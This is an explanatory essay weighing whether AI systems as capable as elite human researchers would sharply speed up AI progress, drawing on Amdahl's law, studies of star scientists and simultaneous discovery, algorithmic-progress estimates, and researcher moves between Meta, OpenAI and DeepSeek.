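# Would AI systems as good as the best human researchers change the pace of AI progress?

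## What is being claimed, and how does AI research turn into progress?

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and are known as frontier laboratories. They already use their models to help build the next ones. The idea behind this goes back decades. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The usual term today is recursive self-improvement, which means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

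One view is that that loop will change the pace of progress sharply only when AI systems match the best human researchers. The argument is that advances at the frontier come from a small number of exceptional researchers, and today's AI systems match only competent ones.

The conclusion is a third claim that needs its own support, because it doesn't follow from the two sentences before it. Even if frontier advances depend on a small elite of researchers and current AI systems fall short of that elite, the pace of progress might not change suddenly when AI systems catch up.

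### Three claims that can come apart

In September 2025, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. That means between ten and ninety-nine people, and it is an informed guess, since nobody has made a count. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly argued on a podcast in June 2026 that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers are enough for meaningful advances (Çıtak, 2026). His claim is about how small a team can be, so it leaves open how many such teams the world could staff.

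Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks that probably tens or hundreds of thousands of people in the world could do the work of finding the remaining ideas in AI. He describes the industry's hiring as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" will find them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Meta was trying to hire his staff at the time with offers that he put at $100 million and more, so he had a reason to talk down the price of researchers.

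Davidson and Altman may both be right. A few dozen people could be making the biggest advances because hardly anyone else has the ability, or because hardly anyone else works in a laboratory with the computing power to test their ideas. In the first case, an AI system would have to match the ability of those few dozen, but in the second, a system at the level of Altman's many thousands might do just as well with the same computing power. The salaries don't settle which explanation is right because, as Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, points out, a tiny difference in skill can produce a huge difference in pay.

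Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, rejects more of the premise. Clark, who works at Anthropic, grants that there are occasional paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But he says people mostly take a system that works, scale up some part of it, fix what breaks and scale again, which he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) offer some statistical support. In data on 809 language models from 2022 to 2025, they attribute 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute, the computing power used to train a model. However, their regressions compare models and developers, and people still had to work out how to use that computing power well.

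The claim about current systems goes out of date quickly. In September 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. Eight months later Clark judged that AI could automate vast stretches of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, though he thought it could not yet invent radical new ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor) make progress where success is easy to verify but cannot yet handle open-ended research. This is a different limit from Clark's, since plenty of competent researchers finish open-ended projects without ever having a radical new idea. Calling the systems "below the elite" may therefore overstate their ability in one respect and understate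 it in another.

The main argument for expecting a sudden change is that software can be copied. A company with an AI system as good as a top human scientist could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Transformer compares this to going from one family doing all AI research to a city the size of New York doing it. The effect is usually measured as a speed-up, the factor by which progress is faster than it would be without that AI help. A speed-up of 2x means two years' progress in one year. Transformer cites interview research that puts the possible jump at 2x to 20x.

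An invented example shows how this claim can fail while the other two hold. A laboratory needs twelve months for each new generation of model. Its few brilliant researchers spend three of those months thinking, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and everyone spends the other nine waiting for experiments and training to finish. AI systems that were merely competent then become as good as those researchers at every part of the research, and they work so fast that the three months shrink to almost nothing. The next generation arrives after about nine months, a speed-up of 12/9, or about 1.3x.

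This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, so when p is a quarter, the total speed-up cannot exceed about 1.33x, however large s is. A defender of the sudden change can reasonably reply that better minds would also pick better experiments and need fewer of them. If the nine months were halved as well, the speed-up would be 2.7x. The speed-up then depends on how much computing power good judgement can save, which we can't work out from the rarity of brilliant people or the level of today's AI.

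Toner and colleagues describe other ways the effect could be smaller than expected. AI research might become fully automated, but with each round yielding too little to sustain the next, so capabilities level off. Or people might keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so the systems improve but still don't match human researchers.

The argument could also be wrong that the pace will change only when AI systems match the best human researchers. Clark expects that even fairly uncreative systems could advance AI by themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones. If so, part of the change would come well before systems reach that level, leaving less to come when they do.

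### From an idea to a better model

Judging any of this requires some knowledge of what researchers at a laboratory do. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. Their forecasts of automation date from 2024, but their description of the work is still useful. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and analysis, in which a bug or a strange result at any point can start a smaller loop.

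One change that Owen used as a test case is sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others. The sparse version skips many of those comparisons to save computing power.

The cycle begins with an idea, in this case that skipping them might do little harm. Forming the idea takes almost no computing power and little labour beyond reading and talking, but it requires judgement, and much depends on it. Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, and one said that a dull topic drags down the whole project. Yet the interviewees seem to spend little of their time on this thinking.

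The researcher then runs a small experiment, which involves writing the simplest version that runs, putting it into a small model and comparing the result with the ordinary method. The computing costs little, but the work is laborious. One interviewee expected five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. The researcher needs judgement to choose the comparison and, when the results are disappointing, to decide whether the fault lies in the idea or the code.

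If the change looks good, it needs a larger experiment, and at this point experiment compute becomes scarce. This is the computing power that a laboratory spends on testing ideas, as opposed to final training or serving users. Small tests can overstate or understate an idea's value. An Epoch AI essay on software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The essay also describes a set of experiments in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less training compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach the same performance. With 30 times more computing power, the advantage grew to 26 times, so the small test alone would have greatly undervalued the transformer. A laboratory cannot test every idea at large scale, so someone has to choose among them with limited evidence.

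Then the change goes into a real training run, together with many others. This takes a lot of engineering, including making the code efficient, spreading the work over a big cluster, tracking down network and hardware faults, and watching the logs. One of Owen's interviewees noted that much of this work never appears in a research paper. It also takes judgement, because the team must either test each change separately, which is slow and costly, or trust its intuition. Some researchers are known for succeeding at what Epoch AI calls "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes at once. A full run takes far more computing power than the earlier small tests, so a bad guess is expensive.

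In the last step, evaluation, the laboratory tests the new model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and people try to work out why it does better or worse than they expected. Running the tests takes some computing power and engineering, and interpreting the results takes judgement, because a model can do well on a benchmark without being much more useful. The team draws on what it learns for its next ideas.

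Laboratories loosely divide this work between two jobs. According to Toner and colleagues, a research scientist comes up with hypotheses, designs experiments, interprets surprises and decides which ideas get computing power. A research engineer writes the code, keeps experiments running, fixes bugs, finds efficiency gains and builds datasets. The jobs overlap a good deal, and one of Owen's interviewees said that most positions in AI combine research and engineering, whatever the title. The distinction is still useful for arguments about AI because the engineer's tasks are easier to test. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks for engineering and running experiments, but none for ideas or research strategy.

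People who believe in a small elite of researchers usually think research taste sets it apart, meaning skill at choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and at interpreting the results. Owen's interviews suggest that the value of taste lies more in the quality of these choices than in their speed. If choosing a direction takes little time, a machine that chooses equally well but a hundred times faster saves little time, whereas one that chooses better could save months of engineering and a lot of experiment compute. Faster engineering help shortens the long steps but doesn't improve the choice of direction.

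When the cycle succeeds, it produces algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that gives the same AI capability for less computing power, or more capability for the same amount. If a new method matches the old method's score with a fifth of the training compute, the efficiency gain is 5. Effective compute is the computing power actually used multiplied by this gain, so the laboratory can train as if its cluster were five times larger. Epoch AI's essay estimates the current rate of progress at around 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x, which shows how hard the rate is to measure. The essay uses the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Some may also come from growth in computing power itself, which increases the benefit of older ideas like the transformer each year. Gains of that kind would continue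 for a while without new ideas.

### Capability, pace and change of pace

Toner and colleagues found that participants at the 2025 workshop easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. It is just as easy to make a more basic mistake and confuse how capable AI is, how fast it is improving, and whether that rate is changing. Readers often mistake a headline about one of these for news about another.

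METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Clark gives rough figures for leading models of 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 6 hours in 2025. Capability rose greatly, but the pace changed little when measured as a yearly multiple, at eightfold, then tenfold, then ninefold. Measured in minutes gained each year, the pace rose steeply, from 3.5 to 36 to 320. A claim that progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete without a scale. Another common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. When the index is plotted over time, the height of the line shows capability, its slope shows the pace, and a bend shows that the pace has changed.

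If the argument about top researchers is right, the trend in AI progress would bend sharply. The bend could be a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump away from the earlier trend, or a lasting change of slope without a jump.

Test scores alone cannot confirm such a prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark for this task fifteen months later. These scores measure what the systems can do, but Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

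Anecdotes about fast work have a similar limitation. A successful researcher at the workshop told Toner and colleagues that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. By Amdahl's law, the whole laboratory can speed up far less than those tasks do.

Even a perfect chart of AI progress can't show how much AI help speeds up research, because measuring the speed-up also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without that help. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, and AI help exactly offsets the resulting slowdown. The chart would show steady progress, even though the speed-up from AI was growing.

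## Do a few scientists produce most scientific advances?

The belief that a small elite drives research is much older than AI, and sociologists and economists have tested it on science in general. Simple counts of papers seem to support it. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and statistician, counted the publications of thousands of chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors shrinks with roughly the square of the number of papers. As a formula, Lotka's law is

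share of authors who write exactly n papers = C / n², with C = 6/π² ≈ 0.608

where C is the constant that makes all the shares add up to one. About 61% of authors write a single paper, a quarter as many (15%) write two, and a ninth as many (7%) write three. To find the share who write ten or more, add up the shares for one to nine papers and subtract the total from one. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/81 is about 1.540, so the combined share is 0.608 × 1.540 = 0.936. That leaves 6.4%, or about one author in sixteen.

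Under the formula, the share of papers written by authors with ten or more depends on the maximum number one author can write. These authors write about 45% of all papers if the maximum is 100, and about 62% if it is 1,000.

These figures don't show what causes the inequality. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton used interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that credit goes disproportionately to scientists who are already famous. When a well-known and an unknown scientist make the same discovery, separately or together, people tend to remember the well-known one. Recognition also brings grants, equipment and good students, which lead to more papers and more recognition.

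Suppose two researchers are equally able and a committee tosses a coin to decide which of them gets a large grant. The winner hires two assistants, publishes three times as much as the other over the next five years, and easily wins the next grant. The winner now looks like a star by number of papers, but if that person had never existed, the other researcher would have had the grant and probably written about as many. Similarly, if the few dozen people whom Davidson credits with the biggest innovations in AI had never existed, other researchers might have had their resources and made similar innovations.

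### Whose work do scientists build on?

Checking which earlier work scientists use is a better test than counting papers. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists turned this into the Ortega hypothesis, that great discoveries depend on many small findings by ordinary scientists. The rival view, that great discoveries depend on the work of earlier great scientists, is often named after Newton, who wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

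Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by examining the references in physics papers. Physicists mostly cited the work of a small number of eminent colleagues, even in fairly minor papers. The Coles concluded that only a few scientists contribute to progress through their published work, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

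Bornmann, de Moya-Anegón and Leydesdorff repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). They examined the articles and conference papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the papers they cited. They reasoned that if Ortega were right, highly cited papers and average papers should cite middling work to the same extent. If Newton were right, highly cited papers should cite earlier highly cited work more often than average papers do. The results fit Newton's view in all four areas.

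Both tests assume that references record what scientists relied on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987) that authors leave much of what influenced them uncited. A famous paper might use an ordinary laboratory's measurement without citing it, because the measurement came through a textbook or as part of a standard technique. Authors who could cite either of two similar papers will also often choose the one by the better-known scientist, an example of the Matthew effect. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, raises the possibility that highly productive scientists mostly cite each other, as the quantum physicists of the 1920s and 1930s did. If so, their papers could cite great work without having depended on it.

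Evidence from the First World War avoids some of these objections, because the war cut scientists off from important work for reasons unrelated to the work's quality. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. The share of references to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%. References to enemy research from before the war did not drop in the same way, which suggests that scientists weren't seeing the new work, rather than refusing to cite it.

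Some fields relied on research from the other side much more than others. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the other side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied even more on enemy research, published about 55% fewer than the estimate for a field that relied only on frontier research from its own country. In the dependent fields, a scientist's chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination had been about one in a thousand per year, and the estimated fall was large enough to reduce it to zero.

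The best papers seem to have mattered most. Iaria and colleagues defined the frontier as the top 1% of papers in a field by citations, then tried wider definitions. The decline was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign work as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, although they had more papers to lose.

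War disrupts research in many other ways, but the results held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had moved to weapons work, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. This is much stronger evidence for Newton's side than reference counts alone. But it concerns exceptional papers, which the researchers picked out using citations up to the present day, and a brilliant paper need not come from a consistently brilliant scientist. It also concerns the loss of a whole bloc's research at once, which is a much bigger shock than losing one scientist from a field that otherwise carries on. Germany's scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and no one could quickly replace all of that research.

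### What colleagues lose

To measure one scientist's effect, economists look for cases in which a star's work ends for reasons unrelated to the research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, working paper 2008, journal article 2010) used sudden deaths. It started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5% of the profession, selected for large grants, high citations, patents, prizes and similar distinctions. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research.

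The researchers then tracked 5,267 coauthors of these stars at American medical schools. They matched 96% of them with comparable scientists whose own star coauthors had not died. They measured output by counting papers, weighting each by how often other scientists cite its journal. After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5–8% relative to the comparison group and did not recover.

Each star had an average of 47 such coauthors, so a loss of 5–8% per coauthor adds up to the output of two to four average coauthors for each star, on top of the papers that the star would have written.

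Losing the star's labour explains only part of the decline in the coauthors' output. On average they had last published with the star nine years earlier, so most were not working on a joint project. Their output fell even when the researchers excluded papers written with the star, and the decline took three or four years to become clear. It was steeper for coauthors who worked on topics closely related to the star's. The researchers found no sign that stars mattered because they could steer grants towards their friends. They concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

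In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied a far larger loss, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities, which began in April 1933. The dismissals stripped some departments of their best scientists and left others intact. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained in both kinds of department. Losing colleagues, even very eminent ones, had no detectable effect on the output of those who stayed.

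This is fairly easy to reconcile with the findings on star deaths, because Waldinger studied people in the same building, whereas Azoulay and colleagues studied people who had worked with the star, only about 12% of whom were at the same institution when the star died. Ideas seem to spread much more between people who work on the same problems, wherever they are, than between people who only work in the same building.

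Students are an exception. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger used the dismissals of mathematics professors to estimate how much faculty quality affects doctoral students. A rise in faculty quality of one standard deviation, a typical difference between departments, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of later becoming a full professor by 10 points.

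Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how the dismissals and the wartime bombing of university buildings affected departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from losing scientists was still visible in 1980. Losing stars was particularly harmful because they attract other good scientists, as Iaria and colleagues note in their summary of this work.

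But many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so a department's loss was not necessarily a loss to science. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) estimates that the arrival of émigré chemists raised American patenting in their fields by 31%. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields, and the inventors already there did not become noticeably more productive.

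### Would someone else have made the discovery?

Even a scientist who makes a great discovery may have little effect on the pace of science if someone else was about to make it. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both came up with natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later examined 264, which he described in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Two people had made the discovery independently in 179 of these cases, three in 51, and four or more in 34.

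In such cases, the discoverer speeds up science only by bringing the result forward, for example by two years if the next person would have published two years later. This can be very valuable if other work depends on the result, but it is worth much less than the whole discovery.

Merton still thought great scientists were important. He pointed to the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made independently. It took 30 other scientists to match them, several of whom were among the greatest of the age. On this account, a great scientist is someone whose work it would take many people to replace. Others would still have made each discovery, but perhaps later, and only if enough of them were working on the right problems.

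A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model in which many people try to make each discovery, each person has a small chance of success, and the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If m is the average number of successes per possible discovery, the chance of exactly k successes is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, so there should be m/3 times as many discoveries with three discoverers as with two. Merton counted 51 with three and 179 with two, which implies that m is about 0.85 and that around 63% of the discoveries people made would have had only one discoverer.

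I would not rely heavily on that number. It comes from collections of famous cases, and "the same discovery" is loosely defined. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people who had supposedly all discovered the conservation of energy and found that they had not all said the same thing. On the other hand, 63% probably overstates how many discoveries depended on one person. Once somebody publishes, rivals who were a year behind usually drop the project, so the record shows a single discoverer.

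### What happens to the field when a star dies

The coauthor study leaves out everyone in a field who never worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) includes them. It covers 452 elite life scientists, again from roughly the top 5%, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, either suddenly or after an illness. It uses the keywords, titles and abstracts of papers to map 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compares them with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive. The counts exclude the stars' own papers.

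After a star scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total still rose about 5.2%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional papers were often good. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, while the number in the bottom quarter barely changed. Most of the people who wrote the additional papers came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the star.

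Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive. The stars probably didn't obstruct them deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel awarding federal grants and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. After the star's death, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% where the star had been in the more cited half of the sample, and by a statistically insignificant 4% in the other half.

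Stars supply their collaborators with new ideas, but they may also discourage others who would have brought different ones. The émigré chemists instead drew newcomers in, possibly because they brought knowledge that was new to America, whereas the largest rises after a star's death came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum. A star may therefore speed up a field early on and hold it back later.

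Losing one scientist from the top 5% therefore does not seem to cause a lasting slowdown in what everyone else in the subfield produces. The star's own future papers are still lost, and the study does not estimate whether the newcomers' work made up for them. The newcomers' arrival also did not increase science's total output, because they moved their effort from other subjects and published no more in total than before.

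Outsiders can also replace a departed star only if they are able to enter the field. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs costly, specialised equipment, the rules for using it probably favour insiders, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research. Frontier AI research is industrial and needs such equipment. Someone outside the laboratories may have the same idea that a departed star would have had, but lack a computing cluster to test it.

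## How far do advances in AI depend on a few researchers?

Frontier laboratories pay as if they depended on a few people. In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that star researchers earn over ten times more than most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times more than an average postdoctoral researcher in AI. His rough figures range from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a star.

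Ho argues that a tiny edge in skill would be enough to explain the stars' success, so they need not be ten or a hundred times better at research. This argument rests on what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the "superstar effect", which needs two conditions.

The first condition is that one person's work can reach a big market. Millions of people can watch the same actor, whereas a truck driver serves one client at a time. In American wage data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. The second condition is that extra people can't easily make up for lower quality. Otherwise, an employer would hire several cheaper people instead of the star. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1%, and no number of slightly slower sprinters could have combined to beat him.

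Ho thinks AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Laboratories also lack the compute to test every idea that a larger staff might suggest.

He illustrates the second point with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

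To see the effect on pay, suppose each insight is worth $100 million to the company, and very good researchers are common enough to cost $1 million each. A second very good researcher adds no new insight, but the star adds a third, so a rival company could profitably offer the star nearly $100 million. The star would then earn about a hundred times as much as a very good researcher while being 1.5 times as good.

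Taken literally, the example implies that a thousand copies of a star researcher would find the same three insights as the original, so a laboratory that already employs the star would gain nothing from the copies. But real stars have limited time, and copies could work on problems that the original never gets to.

The example also assumes that very good researchers all notice the same things. If each had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two together would average 10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6 insights, more than the star would. Ho offers the example as an illustration and says he knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

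Ho gives several other reasons for high pay. Top researchers know trade secrets, such as the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Many also manage teams, so part of their value comes from other people's work. And companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a lot to improve their chances slightly. Ho compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

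Trade secrets and competition between companies can make a researcher very valuable to an employer without making AI progress much faster. A secret can be worth a lot of money to a rival that lacks it, but the laboratory where the researcher learned it already has the result. Pay is therefore weak evidence of how much the field would lose without its top researchers.

### Do a few ideas account for most of the progress?

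Another approach is to look at the advances themselves. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which innovations were responsible.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, which remove one component of a system to measure how much worse it gets. Starting from a small modern transformer, they put back older versions of parts such as the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer,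 made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes the researchers couldn't test, such as better data, the estimated total gain was less than 100-fold.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as in the comparison described earlier, from 7.9x at an easy performance target to 29x at a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave the following estimates:

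| Change | Efficiency gain by 2023 | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360x, allowing for rounding, so each one's share is calculated using logarithms. The transformer's share, for example, is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%. The second change is in how to divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that training data should grow as fast as model size.

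On these figures, two ideas account for 88% of the gain. The result rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as conclusive the general finding that algorithmic gains have favoured large scale, which seems too strong for models this small. But the two ideas still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small innovations could explain the gap. Even if small innovations explain all of it, the two big ideas would still account for about 70% of the progress.

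The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. That would be another case of one idea making a large difference.

The two ideas that account for 88% of the estimated gain came from papers with 30 authors in total, which is fairly close to Davidson's "double digits". *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer in 2017, has eight authors, and the Chinchilla paper has 22.

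Author lists can overstate or understate how many people an advance depended on. Perhaps only two or three people on each paper had the crucial insight. But the transformer paper built on earlier work on attention, and much of the 352x appeared only after other people had built far larger computing clusters. At 2017 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77x. Eminent researchers also make mistakes. The Kaplan paper, whose ten authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, gave advice on dividing the budget that turned out to be wrong.

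A few ideas can also account for much of the progress when there are no differences in talent, so such a pattern doesn't prove that some researchers are better than others. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent a long research run improving an image-recognition model. Accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points. The first change the agent accepted gave the largest gain, and many small refinements supplied the rest. The same agent produced all of these ideas, so differences in ability can't explain why one helped more than the others. However, this was one run on a small task, where the easy gains probably come first.

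A company's results vary in a similar way. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Some of that gap exists because the models were built for different purposes. Still, a company's research staff changes much less from one model to the next than its efficiency does.

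### What happened when researchers moved

In AI, the closest equivalent to a star scientist's death, which other studies have used to measure a star's influence, is a star researcher's move between companies. Moves are much worse natural experiments than deaths, because companies recruit stars when they are already changing many other things.

Meta is the clearest case. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 lagged behind its rivals' models, and SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had identified two shortcomings, talent and compute. He tried to fix both. Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to HuffPost Greece's *Meta και Ζούκερμπεργκ παρουσιάζουν το Muse Spark*, the company recruited more than 50 researchers from rivals including OpenAI, Anthropic and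 Google. It then froze hiring and split the unit into four smaller groups. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years, left during the overhaul, according to Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026).

On an investor call in July 2025, Zuckerberg said that hundreds or thousands of people can work productively on Instagram or the advertising system because no one needs to understand the whole thing (Meta, 2025). For frontier research, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", with more compute per person.

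The first result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it a score of 52 on a composite index of benchmarks, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder Full came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026).

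The new researchers probably had a lot to do with this recovery. But Muse Spark was a reasoning model and Maverick was not, so the jump from 18 to 52 includes the effect of a method that rivals had already adopted. Meta was also spending far more. Ynetnews' *Meta unveils Muse Spark AI model to regain ground* puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $115–135 billion, nearly double the previous year's. Meta trained Muse Wonder at a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

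One of Meta's figures avoids some of these problems. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's rebuilt training methods reach the same capability as Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Extra chips can't explain that reduction, and the comparison covers only the first stage of training, before the model learns to reason. But this is still Meta's claim about its own product, and the comparison is with a disappointing predecessor. The new staff also knew how rivals trained their models. If Meta caught up largely by learning what others already knew, the hiring spree changed Meta's position much more than it changed the pace of AI progress.

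OpenAI stayed near the front of AI development after losing several people whom many would count among the field's stars. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two other research leaders announced their departures that September, according to Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index.

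OpenAI's record suggests that no single departure was fatal, but the company might have been further ahead if everyone had stayed. Again, much else changed, including the company's size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which would mean about five times as many people after two years. OpenAI also kept the ideas that the people who left had already contributed. And it may be too early to see the full effect of the departures, because in the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the fall in output after a star's death took three or four years to become clear.

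OpenAI's more recent departures are weaker evidence on this question than the headlines suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a count of thirteen senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, but the ten people listed in Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* include the heads of revenue, marketing and ethics, and only one has the title of research scientist.

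The Chinese company DeepSeek is a different kind of test, because it came close to the frontier with a team that was little known abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000–200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

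DeepSeek's researchers had important ideas of their own, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute. Ho suggests that a shortage of compute pushes such companies towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But o1 had already shown that reasoning models worked. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from its Claude models, a shortcut that works only if someone else has already built a strong model.

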